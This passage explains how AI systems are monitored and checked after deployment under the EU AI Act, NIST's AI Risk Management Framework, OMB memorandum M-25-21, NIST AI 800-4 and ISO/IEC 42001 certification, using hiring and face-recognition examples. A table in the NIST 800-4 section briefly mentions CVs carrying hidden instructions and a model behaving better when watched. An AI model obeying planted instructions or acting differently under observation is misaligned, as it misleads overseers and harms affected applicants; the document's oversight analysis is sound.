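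Even if the powers apply, recalling a model achieves nothing when no customer has it. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that regulators could instead restrict a model's internet access until the developer fixes the problem. That would address the cause of these incidents more directly, because the models reached their victims through the internet.

### Checking what developers declare

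An open letter from The Future Society and other organisations, which Uuk summarises, points out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. It urges the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations, including how much computing power a company used and whether its evaluation results are correct. Fortune reported in July that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. There are also tools for complaints and whistleblowers, and a reporting channel for companies that build on other companies' models. The provider of the CV-screening tool could use that channel if its supplier withheld information.

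The AI Office is also considering "embedded evaluation", in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's internal models, staff and documents over an extended period. They could examine incident records and models used only within the company, which ordinary evaluators rarely see. The European Commission's *Call for participants* announces a workshop on the idea for January 2027. Topics include who should grade the evaluators, how long they should stay and when a developer may redact their findings.

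## What does NIST ask organisations to monitor and have checked?

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page describes it as intended for voluntary use by anyone who designs, develops, uses or evaluates AI. Its core is a set of 72 outcomes, such as a working inventory of AI systems, and each organisation decides how to achieve them.

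### Four functions

The outcomes fall under four functions. Govern concerns the organisation itself, including its policies on AI and who is responsible for what. Under Map, the organisation works out what a system is for, whom it could affect and what might go wrong. Measure covers testing and tracking those risks, and Manage covers what the organisation does about them.

An employer that buys a CV-screening tool might make its head of recruitment responsible for it (Govern) and note that the tool could penalise career breaks (Map). It would then compare the shortlisting rates of men and women every month (Measure) and stop using the tool if the gap grew too wide (Manage).

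According to NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the actions under these functions "do not constitute a checklist". Organisations may select the outcomes that suit their needs and resources. A company can therefore truthfully say it uses the framework without monitoring anything after release.

### What should be in place after release

Eight of the outcomes directly concern systems in use. The right-hand column below illustrates how the maker of the CV-screening tool might achieve each one.

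| Outcome | What should be in place | In the hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| GOVERN 1.5 | "Ongoing monitoring and periodic review of the risk management process", with defined roles and a review frequency | The company decides who reviews its monitoring plan, and how often |
| MEASURE 1.3 | Regular assessments that involve "internal experts who did not serve as front-line developers", independent assessors, or both | A colleague from another team checks the bias figures |
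| MEASURE 2.4 | Monitoring of the "functionality and behavior" of the system and its components in production | Staff check a sample of extracted CVs every month |
| MEASURE 3.1 | Ways to track "existing, unanticipated, and emergent AI risks" | Somebody looks for faults that the original tests did not cover |
| MANAGE 2.4 | The means, and a responsible person, to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system that departs from its intended use | A named manager can switch off the tool |
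| MANAGE 3.2 | Monitoring of "pre-trained models which are used for development" | The company retests the supplier's language model after each update |
| MANAGE 4.1 | "Post-deployment AI system monitoring plans" that cover user feedback, appeals, incident response and changes | Applicants can ask a person to reconsider a rejection |
| MANAGE 4.3 | Communication of incidents and errors to those involved, "including affected communities" | The company tells employers and rejected applicants about the penalty for employment gaps |

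GOVERN 1.5 covers reviews of the organisation's risk management, while MEASURE 2.4 covers the tool itself. Under GOVERN 1.5 alone, a company could review its procedures on time every year without looking at any of the tool's outputs.

The framework covers the hiring example better than the AI Act does in two ways. MANAGE 3.2 addresses models from outside suppliers, the source of the fault. MANAGE 4.3 would also call for informing the women the tool rejected, while the AI Act's duties to inform are owed mainly to deployers and authorities.

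The eight outcomes set no numbers for how often to monitor a system or how badly it must perform before someone switches it off. Under MAP 1.5 the organisation sets its own risk tolerance, and under MEASURE 2.6 it shows that the remaining risk stays within that tolerance. A face recognition company that tolerates 300 wrongly flagged passengers a day could satisfy both outcomes as fully as one that tolerates ten. NIST issues no certificates, so it would not compare the two companies.

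Under MEASURE 1.1, NIST asks organisations to document any risks that they will not or cannot measure. For the CV-screening tool, that entry would probably cover the suitable applicants it rejects. An employer who read it would learn of a risk that good accuracy figures might hide.

### A colleague can count as independent

MEASURE 1.3, the framework's main provision on independence, calls for assessments involving internal experts who were not "front-line developers" of the system "and/or" independent assessors. An organisation can therefore use internal experts alone. These experts only have to be "involved in" the assessments, and need not lead them or approve the results. Even a product manager whose bonus depends on sales could qualify, since they may not have written any of the code.

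The same outcome recommends consulting users, outside specialists and affected communities, but only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so an organisation that tolerates a lot of risk can consult fewer people.

There is a reasonable case for letting colleagues do the checking, because they can see the code, the training data and the complaints, and a small company may have nobody else to ask. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another US agency, similarly says in *Independent Evaluations* (2024) that an organisation's own assessment benefits from its access to relevant material and often serves as the starting point for an independent one. NTIA considers both kinds important.

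NIST argues that independent review can reduce "internal biases and potential conflicts of interest". A colleague from another team can help reduce bias by questioning assumptions that the developers no longer notice, but a potential conflict of interest remains because they all work for a company that loses money if the launch is delayed. A review by colleagues is still a first-party check, so a customer whose supplier cites MEASURE 1.3 should ask whether the supplier used internal experts, independent assessors or both.

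### The Generative AI Profile

On 26 July 2024, NIST added a generative AI profile, AI 600-1, which applies the framework to twelve risks that the technology creates or makes worse. The risks, listed in the online summary *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, include confabulation (fluent but false output), breaches of data privacy, and access to information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to another summary, *Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) and AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, the profile suggests more than 200 actions, which NIST links to the main framework.

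The profile mostly helps an organisation decide what to monitor. Suppose an employer runs a chatbot that answers questions about parental leave. Under MEASURE 2.4 alone, the employer might track response times and complaints. The profile's entry on confabulation gives it a reason to also compare a sample of answers with the leave policy. Complaints would miss many wrong answers, because an employee has no reason to complain about an answer that seems plausible.

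### Version 1.0 and its successor

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework, according to NIST's page for the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). None of the eight outcomes in the table mentions these subjects, so the instruction gave NIST no reason to change them. It bears more directly on the workforce diversity outcomes in GOVERN 3. If NIST revises the Generative AI Profile in the same way, it could also remove material there, because the profile's twelve risks include environmental impacts and information integrity.

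NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, on 9 December 2026 for public comment. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", a term NIST now applies to AI generally, including ordinary systems. The illustration with the announcement still shows Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Version 1.0 remains the latest final version, but a contract that cites an outcome by number should now also state the version.

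### What federal agencies must do

US federal agencies have less freedom than companies. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set binding minimum practices for their "high-impact" AI in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). Agencies had 365 days, until April 2026, to document that they follow the practices. They must safely stop using any high-impact AI that does not comply.

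OMB considers AI high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as people's rights, safety or access to services. It presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including screening applicants for federal jobs and searching for faces in public places. The category merges two from the Biden administration's guidance, as Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains, and much of the earlier approach survives.

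Agencies must carry out testing and periodic human review "where feasible", to identify harm to a system's performance or security and possible violations of privacy or civil rights law. They must design the monitoring to detect unforeseen circumstances, changes to the system and "changes to the context of use or associated data". That last phrase covers the railway station, where the light and the cameras changed but the software stayed the same. But Vought sets no interval or error rate, and an agency with few staff could cite "where feasible" as an excuse to do less.

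The memorandum also defines a "significant modification" more broadly than the AI Act defines a substantial one, because it includes updates to the conditions in which an agency uses a system. New cameras would probably qualify. Winter light fits the definition less easily, because the agency did not make that change. But the clause on reassessment mentions only modifications to the underlying system, so an agency could argue that even new cameras do not require a reassessment.

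The independent review covers the impact assessment, which the agency completes before deployment and updates periodically. The reviewer must be somebody "within the agency who has not been involved in the development". The reviewer's comments go into the assessment and to the official who accepts the risk, and that official may accept it despite them. This is firmer than MEASURE 1.3 because an agency cannot skip the review. But the reviewer does not have to test the system or look at monitoring data, and Vought does not require anyone outside the agency to do so either.

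An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of the minimum practices for a particular system after finding, in writing, that the practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. Waivers must be recertified every year, and the agency must report each one to OMB and publish a summary. Pilots are exempt if they are small, short and certified by the chief AI officer, although agencies must still apply the practices where practicable. This exemption could leave a gap in safeguards when real users first use a system, which is often during a pilot.

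The memorandum does not cover national security systems, and intelligence agencies are exempt from the minimum practices. Other agencies, except the Department of Defense, must publish an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year, but they do not have to publish their monitoring results.

M-25-21 does not mention NIST's framework, so the memorandum does not make the framework compulsory. But its few sentences on monitoring contain no method, so agencies must find one elsewhere, and NIST's outcomes are an obvious place to start.

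### Contracts, state laws and bank examiners

State laws sometimes refer to NIST's work. Under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2025, a company can avoid liability for a violation that it discovers through an internal review if it substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. This gives companies a reason to look for their own mistakes, whereas a penalty alone may discourage them from looking.

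A customer can make NIST's outcomes binding by writing specific requirements into a contract. A clause that requires a supplier to "align with the NIST AI RMF" achieves very little, because the supplier may choose which outcomes to adopt. A hospital buying a triage tool could instead require monthly error rates under MEASURE 2.4, an assessor from outside the company under MEASURE 1.3, and notice within two days of any incident under MANAGE 4.3. A supplier that ignored those terms would be in breach of contract, even though NIST would not be involved.

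Officials also inspect some organisations under other rules. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the US, has a framework for examiners evaluating how banks use AI in areas such as credit decisions and fraud detection. OCC (2026) includes sections on performance monitoring and on "Internal Audit & Independent Challenge". Examiners may therefore read a bank's monitoring records.

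### What practitioners told NIST

Under the framework, organisations should monitor their systems, but it gives little guidance on how. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation therefore studied how people in the field monitor AI systems and what difficulties they face. Rao and colleagues published the results in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4.

The work began in April 2025 with 23 papers, from which the researchers drafted a set of monitoring categories. They also asked three language models to propose categories from the papers' abstracts. They then held three online workshops in April and May: one for 33 federal staff, one for 26 invited outside experts, and a large one with 157 participants. Altogether the workshops drew staff from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. (The three attendance figures add up to 216, but the report also gives a total of over 250.)

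Participants in the large workshop devised their own categories before they saw NIST's, so they were less likely to agree with the draft by default. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop statements by theme, and the reading list grew to 87 papers. The final version has six categories. The hiring examples below are illustrative.

| Category | What people measure | In the hiring example | A difficulty in the report |
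|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Errors in extracted CVs | Correct answers arrive late or never |
| Operational | Whether the service runs consistently | Outages and response times | Logs are scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Whether recruiters notice planted errors | Mostly unhappy users answer pop-up surveys |
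| Security | Exposure to attacks and misuse | CVs with hidden instructions | A model may behave better when someone is watching |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and guidelines | Completeness of required logs | Rules change and differ between places |
| Large-scale impacts | Properties with wide effects on people | Women's chances across all 200 employers | Harm may be invisible in any single case |

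The categories overlap, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge, but they are useful for finding gaps. A company whose dashboard shows only outages and response times has covered one of the six categories. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature and had the widest range of reported problems. The report suggests that researchers may have neglected this category. Security took up a larger share of the literature than of the workshop comments.

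People mostly wanted better methods for measuring the aspects of functionality they had already identified, but for compliance they were often unsure what to measure. This uncertainty is unsurprising when a law such as the AI Act requires systematic monitoring without naming any metrics.

Five groups of problems affected every category. The most basic is a lack of trusted methods and tools. One participant described "a lack of standards to monitor post-deployment monitoring against", and another asked whether anyone had assessed the commercial tools. An organisation can buy monitoring software but has little basis for judging whether it works. Part of the problem is that useful measures depend on how a system is used. One participant explained that every use case had its own way of generating metrics, which prevented the organisation from building shared monitoring tools.

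Model developers and their customers each see only part of a system, which makes this worse. Logs that would help both sides may contain personal data that neither can lawfully share. Some employees also use AI through personal accounts, which their employer cannot monitor.

The remaining groups concern the pace of change, incentives and resources. Suppliers release new features before customers have worked out how to monitor the old ones, and according to one of the papers, standards written today are unlikely to be sufficient in a year. Participants saw few incentives to report incidents, and one said that developers won't build monitoring features unless customers are willing to pay for them. Even a well-intentioned organisation may measure whatever it already has data on, or improve a metric without improving the system. Monitoring also costs money and needs staff who understand AI.

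### How much weight the NIST report can bear

AI 800-4 is good evidence that practitioners meet these problems, but it cannot show how common or serious each one is. The number of comments on a subject partly reflects who attended. The organisers invited the participants to the smaller workshops. At the large one, about 84 of the 157 people described themselves as academic researchers and about 42 said they deployed or distributed AI (people could choose more than one role). NIST staff took notes instead of recording the sessions, so the quotations are only nearly verbatim. Rao and colleagues also do not report how often the two reviewers agreed on a classification.

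The literature search ended in June 2025, so the report does not cover what companies have since learned from running AI agents on a large scale. It is most relevant to generative AI, although many of the problems it describes apply equally to a simple scoring model.

The report does not prescribe a method. It mainly offers an organised list of gaps, barriers and open questions, including how monitoring differs from an audit. A company could not use it to decide how many CVs to check each month, for example. This is reasonable for a first survey of the field, but it leaves practitioners without the guidance they repeatedly requested.

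NIST continued this work with a workshop on incident management in May 2026, which had more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the resulting report in November. Areas for future work include monitoring and evidence collection, sharing information about incidents, and clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users. Participants in the 2025 workshops were also unclear about these responsibilities, and some asked who should do the monitoring.

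### Guidance that nobody has to show

Voluntary guidance suits a field with so few settled methods. If Congress had fixed a list of metrics in 2023, companies might still be measuring what suited that year's models. Outcomes stated in general terms also fit many kinds of organisation. NIST could add the Generative AI Profile after 18 months without new legislation, whereas the EU needed an amending regulation to change the AI Act's dates.

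Almost four years passed between the first version of the framework and the draft of the second, so this speed is easy to exaggerate. NIST's freedom from the legislature also has a drawback, because a White House plan was enough to start the revision and decide which subjects it should drop.

A more serious weakness is that organisations never have to show the results to anyone outside, even though many of the outcomes call for documentation. Suppose the maker of the CV-screening tool discovers the penalty for employment gaps and does nothing. Under the AI Act's high-risk rules, it would be breaking the law. If it had only adopted NIST's framework, it would be ignoring MANAGE 4.3 but not breaking any NIST rule, though US discrimination law would still apply.

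The framework is therefore most useful to organisations that already want to monitor their systems and need help organising the work. Careless organisations can still cite it in their marketing. A customer can tell the two apart fairly easily by asking the supplier which outcomes it left out, who carried out its last assessment under MEASURE 1.3, and what its most recent figures under MEASURE 2.4 were.

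## What does an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate verify?

A company can have an outside body certify that its AI management system meets ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that ISO and IEC published in December 2023. The certificate does not confirm that any of the company's AI systems is accurate, fair or safe.

### A standard for organisations

Management-system standards describe how to run an organisation, not what it should produce. A bakery and a car factory can both be certified to the best-known one, ISO 9001 on quality, because it does not set requirements for specific products. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same structure, so a company that already follows one of the two standards can add the other fairly easily.

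The standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI-based products or services, "regardless of size, type and nature". Its scope is so broad that it could hardly set a maximum error rate. Each organisation sets its own objectives, and the standard requires it to pursue them in an orderly way. European standards bodies adopted the text unchanged in March 2026, but adoption alone gives it no legal effect under the AI Act.

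### Monitoring, audits and corrections

Under clause 9.1, an organisation decides what to measure, how and when, and then evaluates the results. *ISO 42001 Requirements*, a summary by the compliance company Advisera, describes this as measuring how well the management system performs. The maker of the CV-screening tool might therefore track the share of monthly bias checks that its staff complete on time. A score of 100% would show that staff completed every check on time, but not what the checks found.

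Clause 9.2 requires internal audits of whether the management system follows the organisation's own rules and the standard. *9 — Performance Evaluation*, an outline from myctrl.tools, lists objectivity and impartiality among the requirements. The auditors can still be employees, so this is a first-party check. Clause 9.3 requires top management to review how the management system has performed, what has changed inside and outside the organisation, and whether the actions from earlier reviews are complete.

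Clause 10 covers nonconformities, meaning failures to meet a requirement. The organisation must correct them, look for the causes and act on what it finds. A wrong output from an AI system is not automatically a nonconformity. If the maker of the CV-screening tool has decided to act only when 4% of extracted CVs contain errors, an error rate of 3% is not a nonconformity, though skipping the monthly check would be.

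Annex A adds 38 controls, which are specific measures for managing AI risks. These are the ones closest to monitoring and incident reporting:

- **Operation and monitoring:** the organisation defines how it will keep a system running, including performance monitoring, repairs, updates and support.
- **Event logs:** it decides when a system must record events, which has to include the time when the system is in use.
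- **Communication of incidents:** it plans how to tell users about incidents.

Annex B explains how to implement the controls. The final draft of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023) has about two pages of guidance on operation and monitoring and less than one on event logs. The incident control is narrower than NIST's equivalent outcome, because a plan that never mentions rejected applicants could satisfy it.

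### The statement of applicability

An organisation does not have to adopt all 38 controls. It compares them with the risks it has identified and lists its choices in a statement of applicability, with reasons for including or leaving out each control. An employer that buys its hiring tool and develops no AI itself might leave out the controls on AI development. Leaving out event logs would be much harder to justify, because the employer would struggle to investigate a complaint without them.

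Certification bodies follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements specific to AI. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board, reproduces most of ISO/IEC 17021-1 and the main clauses of ISO/IEC 42006. Auditors must confirm that the organisation has identified the controls its risk assessment calls for. But the organisation writes that assessment itself, so a risk it overlooks may not lead to any control.

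The certificate must state which version of the statement of applicability it is based on. A customer can't tell from the version number which controls the supplier left out, and neither standard requires the supplier to publish the statement, so the customer has to ask for it.

### From application to renewal

The initial audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the documents that describe the management system and judge whether the company is ready. In stage 2, they use interviews, observation and records to check whether the company does what the documents describe. They work from samples and must state this in their report.

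The company must correct any major nonconformity before getting a certificate. If the certification body cannot verify the correction within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat that stage. For a minor nonconformity, an acceptable plan to correct it is enough. The people who carried out the audit must not decide whether to grant the certificate.

A certificate normally lasts three years. The certification body carries out a surveillance audit at least once every calendar year except the year of recertification, and the first must take place within 12 months of the certification decision. Later audits can be more than a year apart because the rule counts calendar years. A surveillance audit does not have to cover the whole management system, but it always covers internal audits, management reviews, complaints, changes and the correction of earlier nonconformities. Before the certificate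 expires, the certification body audits the whole system for recertification.

The certification body can also do special audits, for example when a company wants to add a product to its certificate. It may visit at short notice or unannounced to investigate a complaint or a change. Companies must report anything that might stop their management system from meeting the standard. The examples on NABCB's checklist include new owners, new managers and major changes to processes, but not a drop in a model's accuracy.

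If a company seriously or persistently fails to meet the requirements, or refuses an audit, the certification body must suspend its certificate. The certificate is then invalid, usually for no more than six months. A company that does not fix the problem in time loses the certificate, or keeps it for only part of its activities.

### Who checks the certifiers?

Private certification bodies inspect companies and award certificates. ISO does neither, as the policy institute CEPA points out. Accreditation bodies assess whether the certifiers are competent and impartial. Many countries have a national accreditation body, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom or Accredia in Italy. Some certifiers have several accreditations. The British Standards Institution (BSI, 2026) announced in March that it had added accreditation from the US body ANAB to those it held from UKAS and the Dutch body RvA.

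In NABCB's accreditation checklist, the certification body lists where its own documents cover each requirement, and NABCB's assessors mark each entry "yes" or "no". Staff from an accreditation body may also observe the certification body auditing a client. ANAB publishes the names of applicants and invites comments, so outsiders can raise concerns about a certification body before ANAB decides whether to accredit it.

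A company can sell certificates without accreditation, so a customer should check whether the certifier is accredited. On request, a certification body must confirm whether a certificate is valid and what it covers. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF), which linked the national accreditation bodies, also offered a public search tool for accredited certificates, IAF CertSearch. The forum closed on 1 January 2026, and its website now refers visitors to Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, according to a notice on IAF's *2020 ISO Survey Results Published* (2021).

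### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds

According to BSI, certification bodies must now comply with ISO/IEC 42006 to be accredited to issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. ISO/IEC 42006 dates from July 2025, so the earliest accredited certificates were issued without it.

Its rules on conflicts of interest bar a certification body from selling its ISO/IEC 42001 clients consultancy on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and from carrying out their internal audits, even under another name. Its auditors can point out a weakness but cannot recommend a specific solution. If they noticed that the CV-screening tool's test CVs contained hardly any employment gaps, they could record the problem but could not design a better test, because they might have to assess their own advice a year later. Clients still pay their certifiers under these rules.

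Each auditor needs at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection and at least one year of work related to AI. They also need 24 hours of training and recent experience of auditing management systems. Together, the audit team must understand machine learning, bias and the client's products, and be able to trace signs of a serious incident back to the part of the management system that failed. A year of AI experience should be enough to follow a monitoring report, but may not be enough to spot a test flaw that the developers missed.

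Team leaders must have taken part in at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Until the end of 2027, three information-security audits can count instead, according to JSA's *JIS Q 42006*, the draft of an identical Japanese edition. The exception is understandable because the field is new and few people have done three AI audits, but it means some team leaders will be fairly new to auditing AI.

ISO/IEC 42006 adds nothing to the general rules on what certification bodies must make public. Those rules require them to publish how they audit and how they protect their impartiality, but most of what they learn about a client is confidential. A customer can find out that a supplier was certified, but not how many nonconformities the auditors found.

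A certificate's scope must include all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. The certificate must also state that it does not authorise the company to label products, processes or services as certified. The company may withhold source code or raw data as confidential, but if the certification body decides it cannot audit properly without them, the audit cannot go ahead.

The provision closest to continuous monitoring is in an annex. If a client manages AI that is high-risk or has a sensitive purpose, the certification body must agree with the client on additional surveillance linked to the client's own monitoring. The agreement can include measurements that prompt an extra check. For example, the maker of the CV-screening tool could agree to tell its certifier whenever women's shortlisting rate fell below 80% of men's in any job category. Someone outside the company would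 then have known within weeks about the fall to 70% for warehouse jobs in April. The certifier would have to consider an extra check but could decide against it.

### How many days do the auditors get?

The length of an audit depends mainly on how many people work on AI and what the organisation does with it. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits* reproduces part of the table in ISO/IEC 42006. For 26 to 45 people, the starting point is 8.5 auditor days for an organisation that develops AI (an "AI producer") and 6 for one that only uses it. An organisation with several roles starts at 11.5. An auditor day is eight hours of one auditor's time, so two auditors can complete 8.5 auditor days of work in just over four working days.

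The certification body then adjusts this figure. In the example below, which uses the guidance in JSA's edition, 40 people work on the CV-screening tool, the certification body classes the company as a producer, and the company sells the tool under two sets of regulations, such as those of the EU and the UK.

| Item | Auditor days |
|---|---|
| Starting point for a producer with 40 people | 8.5 |
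| Second set of regulations | 1.0 |
| One high-risk system (the guidance suggests 0.5 to 2.0) | 1.0 |
| One AI system and one supplier contract (the first five of each are included) | 0 |
| **Initial audit** | **10.5** |
| Each surveillance audit, about a third of the initial audit | 3.5 |
| Recertification, at least two-thirds of an initial audit | 7.0 |

The auditors should normally spend at least 70% of the initial audit, or just over seven days, examining the company in person or remotely, and the rest planning and writing the report. In an ordinary year they have three and a half days for everything, including complaints, internal audits and management reviews. They could read the company's monthly bias figures, but would have little time left to test the tool themselves.

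The results also depend on the certifier's method. In one of the standard's examples, a producer of automotive AI with 125 people starts at 12 days and ends up at 13.2. A second method, applied to a similar company with two AI systems, gives 13.2 to 18 days.

### A certified company with a degraded model

Suppose the maker of the railway station's face recognition system gets its certificate in September, and by December the winter light and cheaper cameras have tripled the system's error rate. Whether the company keeps its certificate depends on how it handled the increase.

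| What the company did | What the auditors are likely to find | What happens to the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the errors in December, told the police and began retraining the model | Monitoring and correction that work | The company keeps it |
| Skipped the checks in its own plan | A nonconformity | The company must correct the problem, and risks suspension if the failure is serious or persistent |
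| Ran every check on time, but only on well-lit images | Complete records and a low error rate | The company probably keeps it |

The model is equally bad in all three cases. In the first, the company deserves to keep its certificate, because a management system exists partly to deal with faults like this one. In the last, the auditors would have grounds for a finding, because they must assess both whether the records are complete and whether the management system is effective. But they would have to think of winter light as a possible problem themselves, as a notified body's assessor would.

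*ISO 42001 for Internal Auditors*, a software vendor's guide, points out that the audit does not test models against performance benchmarks. The general standard requires auditors to consider whether the management system enables the client to meet its legal requirements, but adds that a certification audit "is not a legal compliance audit".

Still, a certificate is useful to a customer choosing between two unfamiliar suppliers. An outsider has confirmed that the certified company has people responsible for its AI, keeps records and has a process for correcting problems. If the police report false matches, the complaint is more likely to reach someone who must deal with it. The police would need test results from their own cameras to find out how often the system is wrong. ISO notes that management system certification can be part of a wider scheme for certifying AI products, which could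 include such tests.

### Who holds certificates, and do they make AI safer?

There appears to be no published worldwide total of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) gives figures for 16 management-system standards, including almost 1.5 million certificates for ISO 9001 and about 97,000 for information security. The survey does not cover ISO/IEC 42001, although it includes a standard with only 26 certificates.

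Known certificate holders include technology companies and public bodies. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced an accredited certificate in November 2024 that covered four services: Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. Customers using other Amazon services could not assume that the certificate covered them. BSI has certified the Saudi standards organisation SASO, which uses AI in its laboratories, and Bureau Veritas' *ISO 42001:2023* names Dubai Police as a client. The trade news site AI CERTs also lists Google Cloud, Microsoft, Anthropic and the security company Darktrace.

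None of this shows whether certification improves the AI systems themselves. AWS passed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 "with no findings", which is good evidence about its management system but not about whether its services make fewer mistakes than before. Companies that sell certificates advertise benefits such as trust, credibility and better decisions, but these are claims rather than measured results.

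Comparing errors and incidents at certified companies with those at similar uncertified companies would provide better evidence. That would be difficult, because careful companies are probably more likely to apply for certification, and companies that monitor well may report more incidents because they find more. Researchers could instead follow the same companies from before certification until several years after it, using tests that the companies did not design. Without such results, any effect of certification on the safety or accuracy of AI systems is unproven.

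## Does meeting one framework count towards another?

A company cannot use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or its adoption of NIST's framework as legal proof that it meets the AI Act. The Act gives a presumption of conformity to companies that follow harmonised standards listed in the EU's Official Journal, but only for the requirements those standards cover. As of December 2026, the list contains one standard, EN 18286 on quality management. However, the three frameworks call for overlapping evidence, so a company does not need to run three monitoring programmes.

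### What the presumption does

Since 1985, EU lawmakers have set general requirements in product laws and left the technical detail to European standards organisations. For the AI Act, two of these organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write the standards at the Commission's request through a joint committee called JTC 21. The Commission then reviews each finished standard and decides whether to list it.

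Following a listed standard shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, as the European Commission explains in its FAQ. Suppose a regulator doubts the quality of the data behind the CV-screening tool. If the provider has followed a listed standard on data quality, the regulator must show that the data violate the Act. Otherwise, the provider must make the case that the data comply.

The presumption can be disproved, and it covers only the requirements that the standard addresses. Following a standard on data quality would not help a provider defend its logging or answer a claim under equality law. A provider gets the presumption by following the standard, and a certificate is at most useful evidence that it does.

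ISO/IEC 42001 became a European standard in March 2026, but the Commission has not listed it. Danish Standards, which runs JTC 21's secretariat, had already told companies in its *Questions from the webinar* that ISO/IEC 42001 would give no presumption of conformity. NIST's framework is not a European standard. Common specifications would have the same effect as listed standards, but none seem to exist yet.

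### Why Europe wrote its own quality standard

The EU normally prefers to adopt international standards, but it passed over ISO/IEC 42001. The European Commission says that the standard's goals and definitions do not match the quality management system the Act requires.

*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, while the Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. The standards also focus on the organisation, while the Act focuses on each product.

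These differences can change what a company does. The maker of the CV-screening tool might rate bias against women as a modest business risk, because rejected applicants are not its customers and rarely find out why they were rejected. Under the Act, the harm to those applicants matters even if it never affects the company.

*EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard* (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026), a presentation for the certification body BSI, describes the same difference in the meaning of "quality". In the ISO 9000 vocabulary, quality means meeting the requirements of customers and other interested parties, while in EN 18286 it means meeting regulatory requirements, including those on health, safety and fundamental rights.

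They also compare ISO/IEC 42001 with Article 17, which lists what a provider's quality management system must contain. They find nothing in ISO/IEC 42001 that corresponds to a strategy for complying with the Act, serious incident reporting or communication with authorities. For post-market monitoring, they find only the evaluation of the organisation's own performance. The standard includes some relevant controls, such as those on data, but a company can leave them out if it gives reasons.

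BSI sells audits and training, so it gains if customers believe they need both standards. It also wrongly states on one slide that every provider or deployer of a high-risk system will need a third-party assessment, when most Annex III providers assess themselves. But the Commission and JRC, which sell no certificates, reached the same conclusion about ISO/IEC 42001.

ISO/IEC 42001 does require organisations to assess how their AI systems could affect individuals and society, and the JRC considers some of its clauses worth reusing. Naderi and colleagues see a high overlap with EN 18286 in leadership, planning, staff competence, documents and internal review. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 therefore already has much of the management structure in place, and most of its remaining work concerns individual products.

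### What EN 18286 contains

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286:2026 on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The Commission listed it on 14 October through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, which is why some accounts give October as its publication date. The presumption of conformity will start to matter when the high-risk rules apply, in December 2027 at the earliest.

The final text is for sale, but anyone can read the contents page of the October 2025 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). The draft's ninth chapter covers systems in use. The questions in the right-hand column are illustrative.

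| Clause in the draft | Subject | Approximate length | A question for the maker of the CV-screening tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.1 | Deployment, operation and monitoring | 1 page | Who watches the tool once employers start using it? |
| 9.2 | Supply chain | 2 pages | What must the language model's supplier disclose before an update? |
| 9.3 | Changes to AI systems | 2 pages | Which updates need a new conformity assessment? |
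| 9.4 | Post-market monitoring | 2 pages | Which data come from the 200 employers, and who evaluates them? |
| 9.5 | Reporting serious incidents | 1 page | Who decides that an event is reportable, and who covers for that person? |
| 9.6 | Nonconformities | 1 page | How does the company correct a fault and prevent another? |

Anyone citing a clause in a contract should check its number in the final text. The draft's ninth chapter ends at 9.6, but Naderi and colleagues refer to a clause 9.7, so the numbering has probably changed.

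The draft's two pages on post-market monitoring cover every kind of high-risk system, so they can hardly include suitable metrics for each. The draft defines monitoring as "repeatedly determining the status of a system, a process or an activity", according to the excerpts in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The drafters added "repeatedly" to the usual ISO definition, so a single check after launch would not qualify, but they did not specify how often to check.

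One annex to the draft standard matches its clauses with those of ISO/IEC 42001, and another does the same for ISO 9001. A certified company can use them to see which of its procedures it can keep. Annex ZA shows which requirements of the AI Act the standard is meant to cover, so it is the one to consult about the presumption of conformity. No annex is devoted to NIST's framework.

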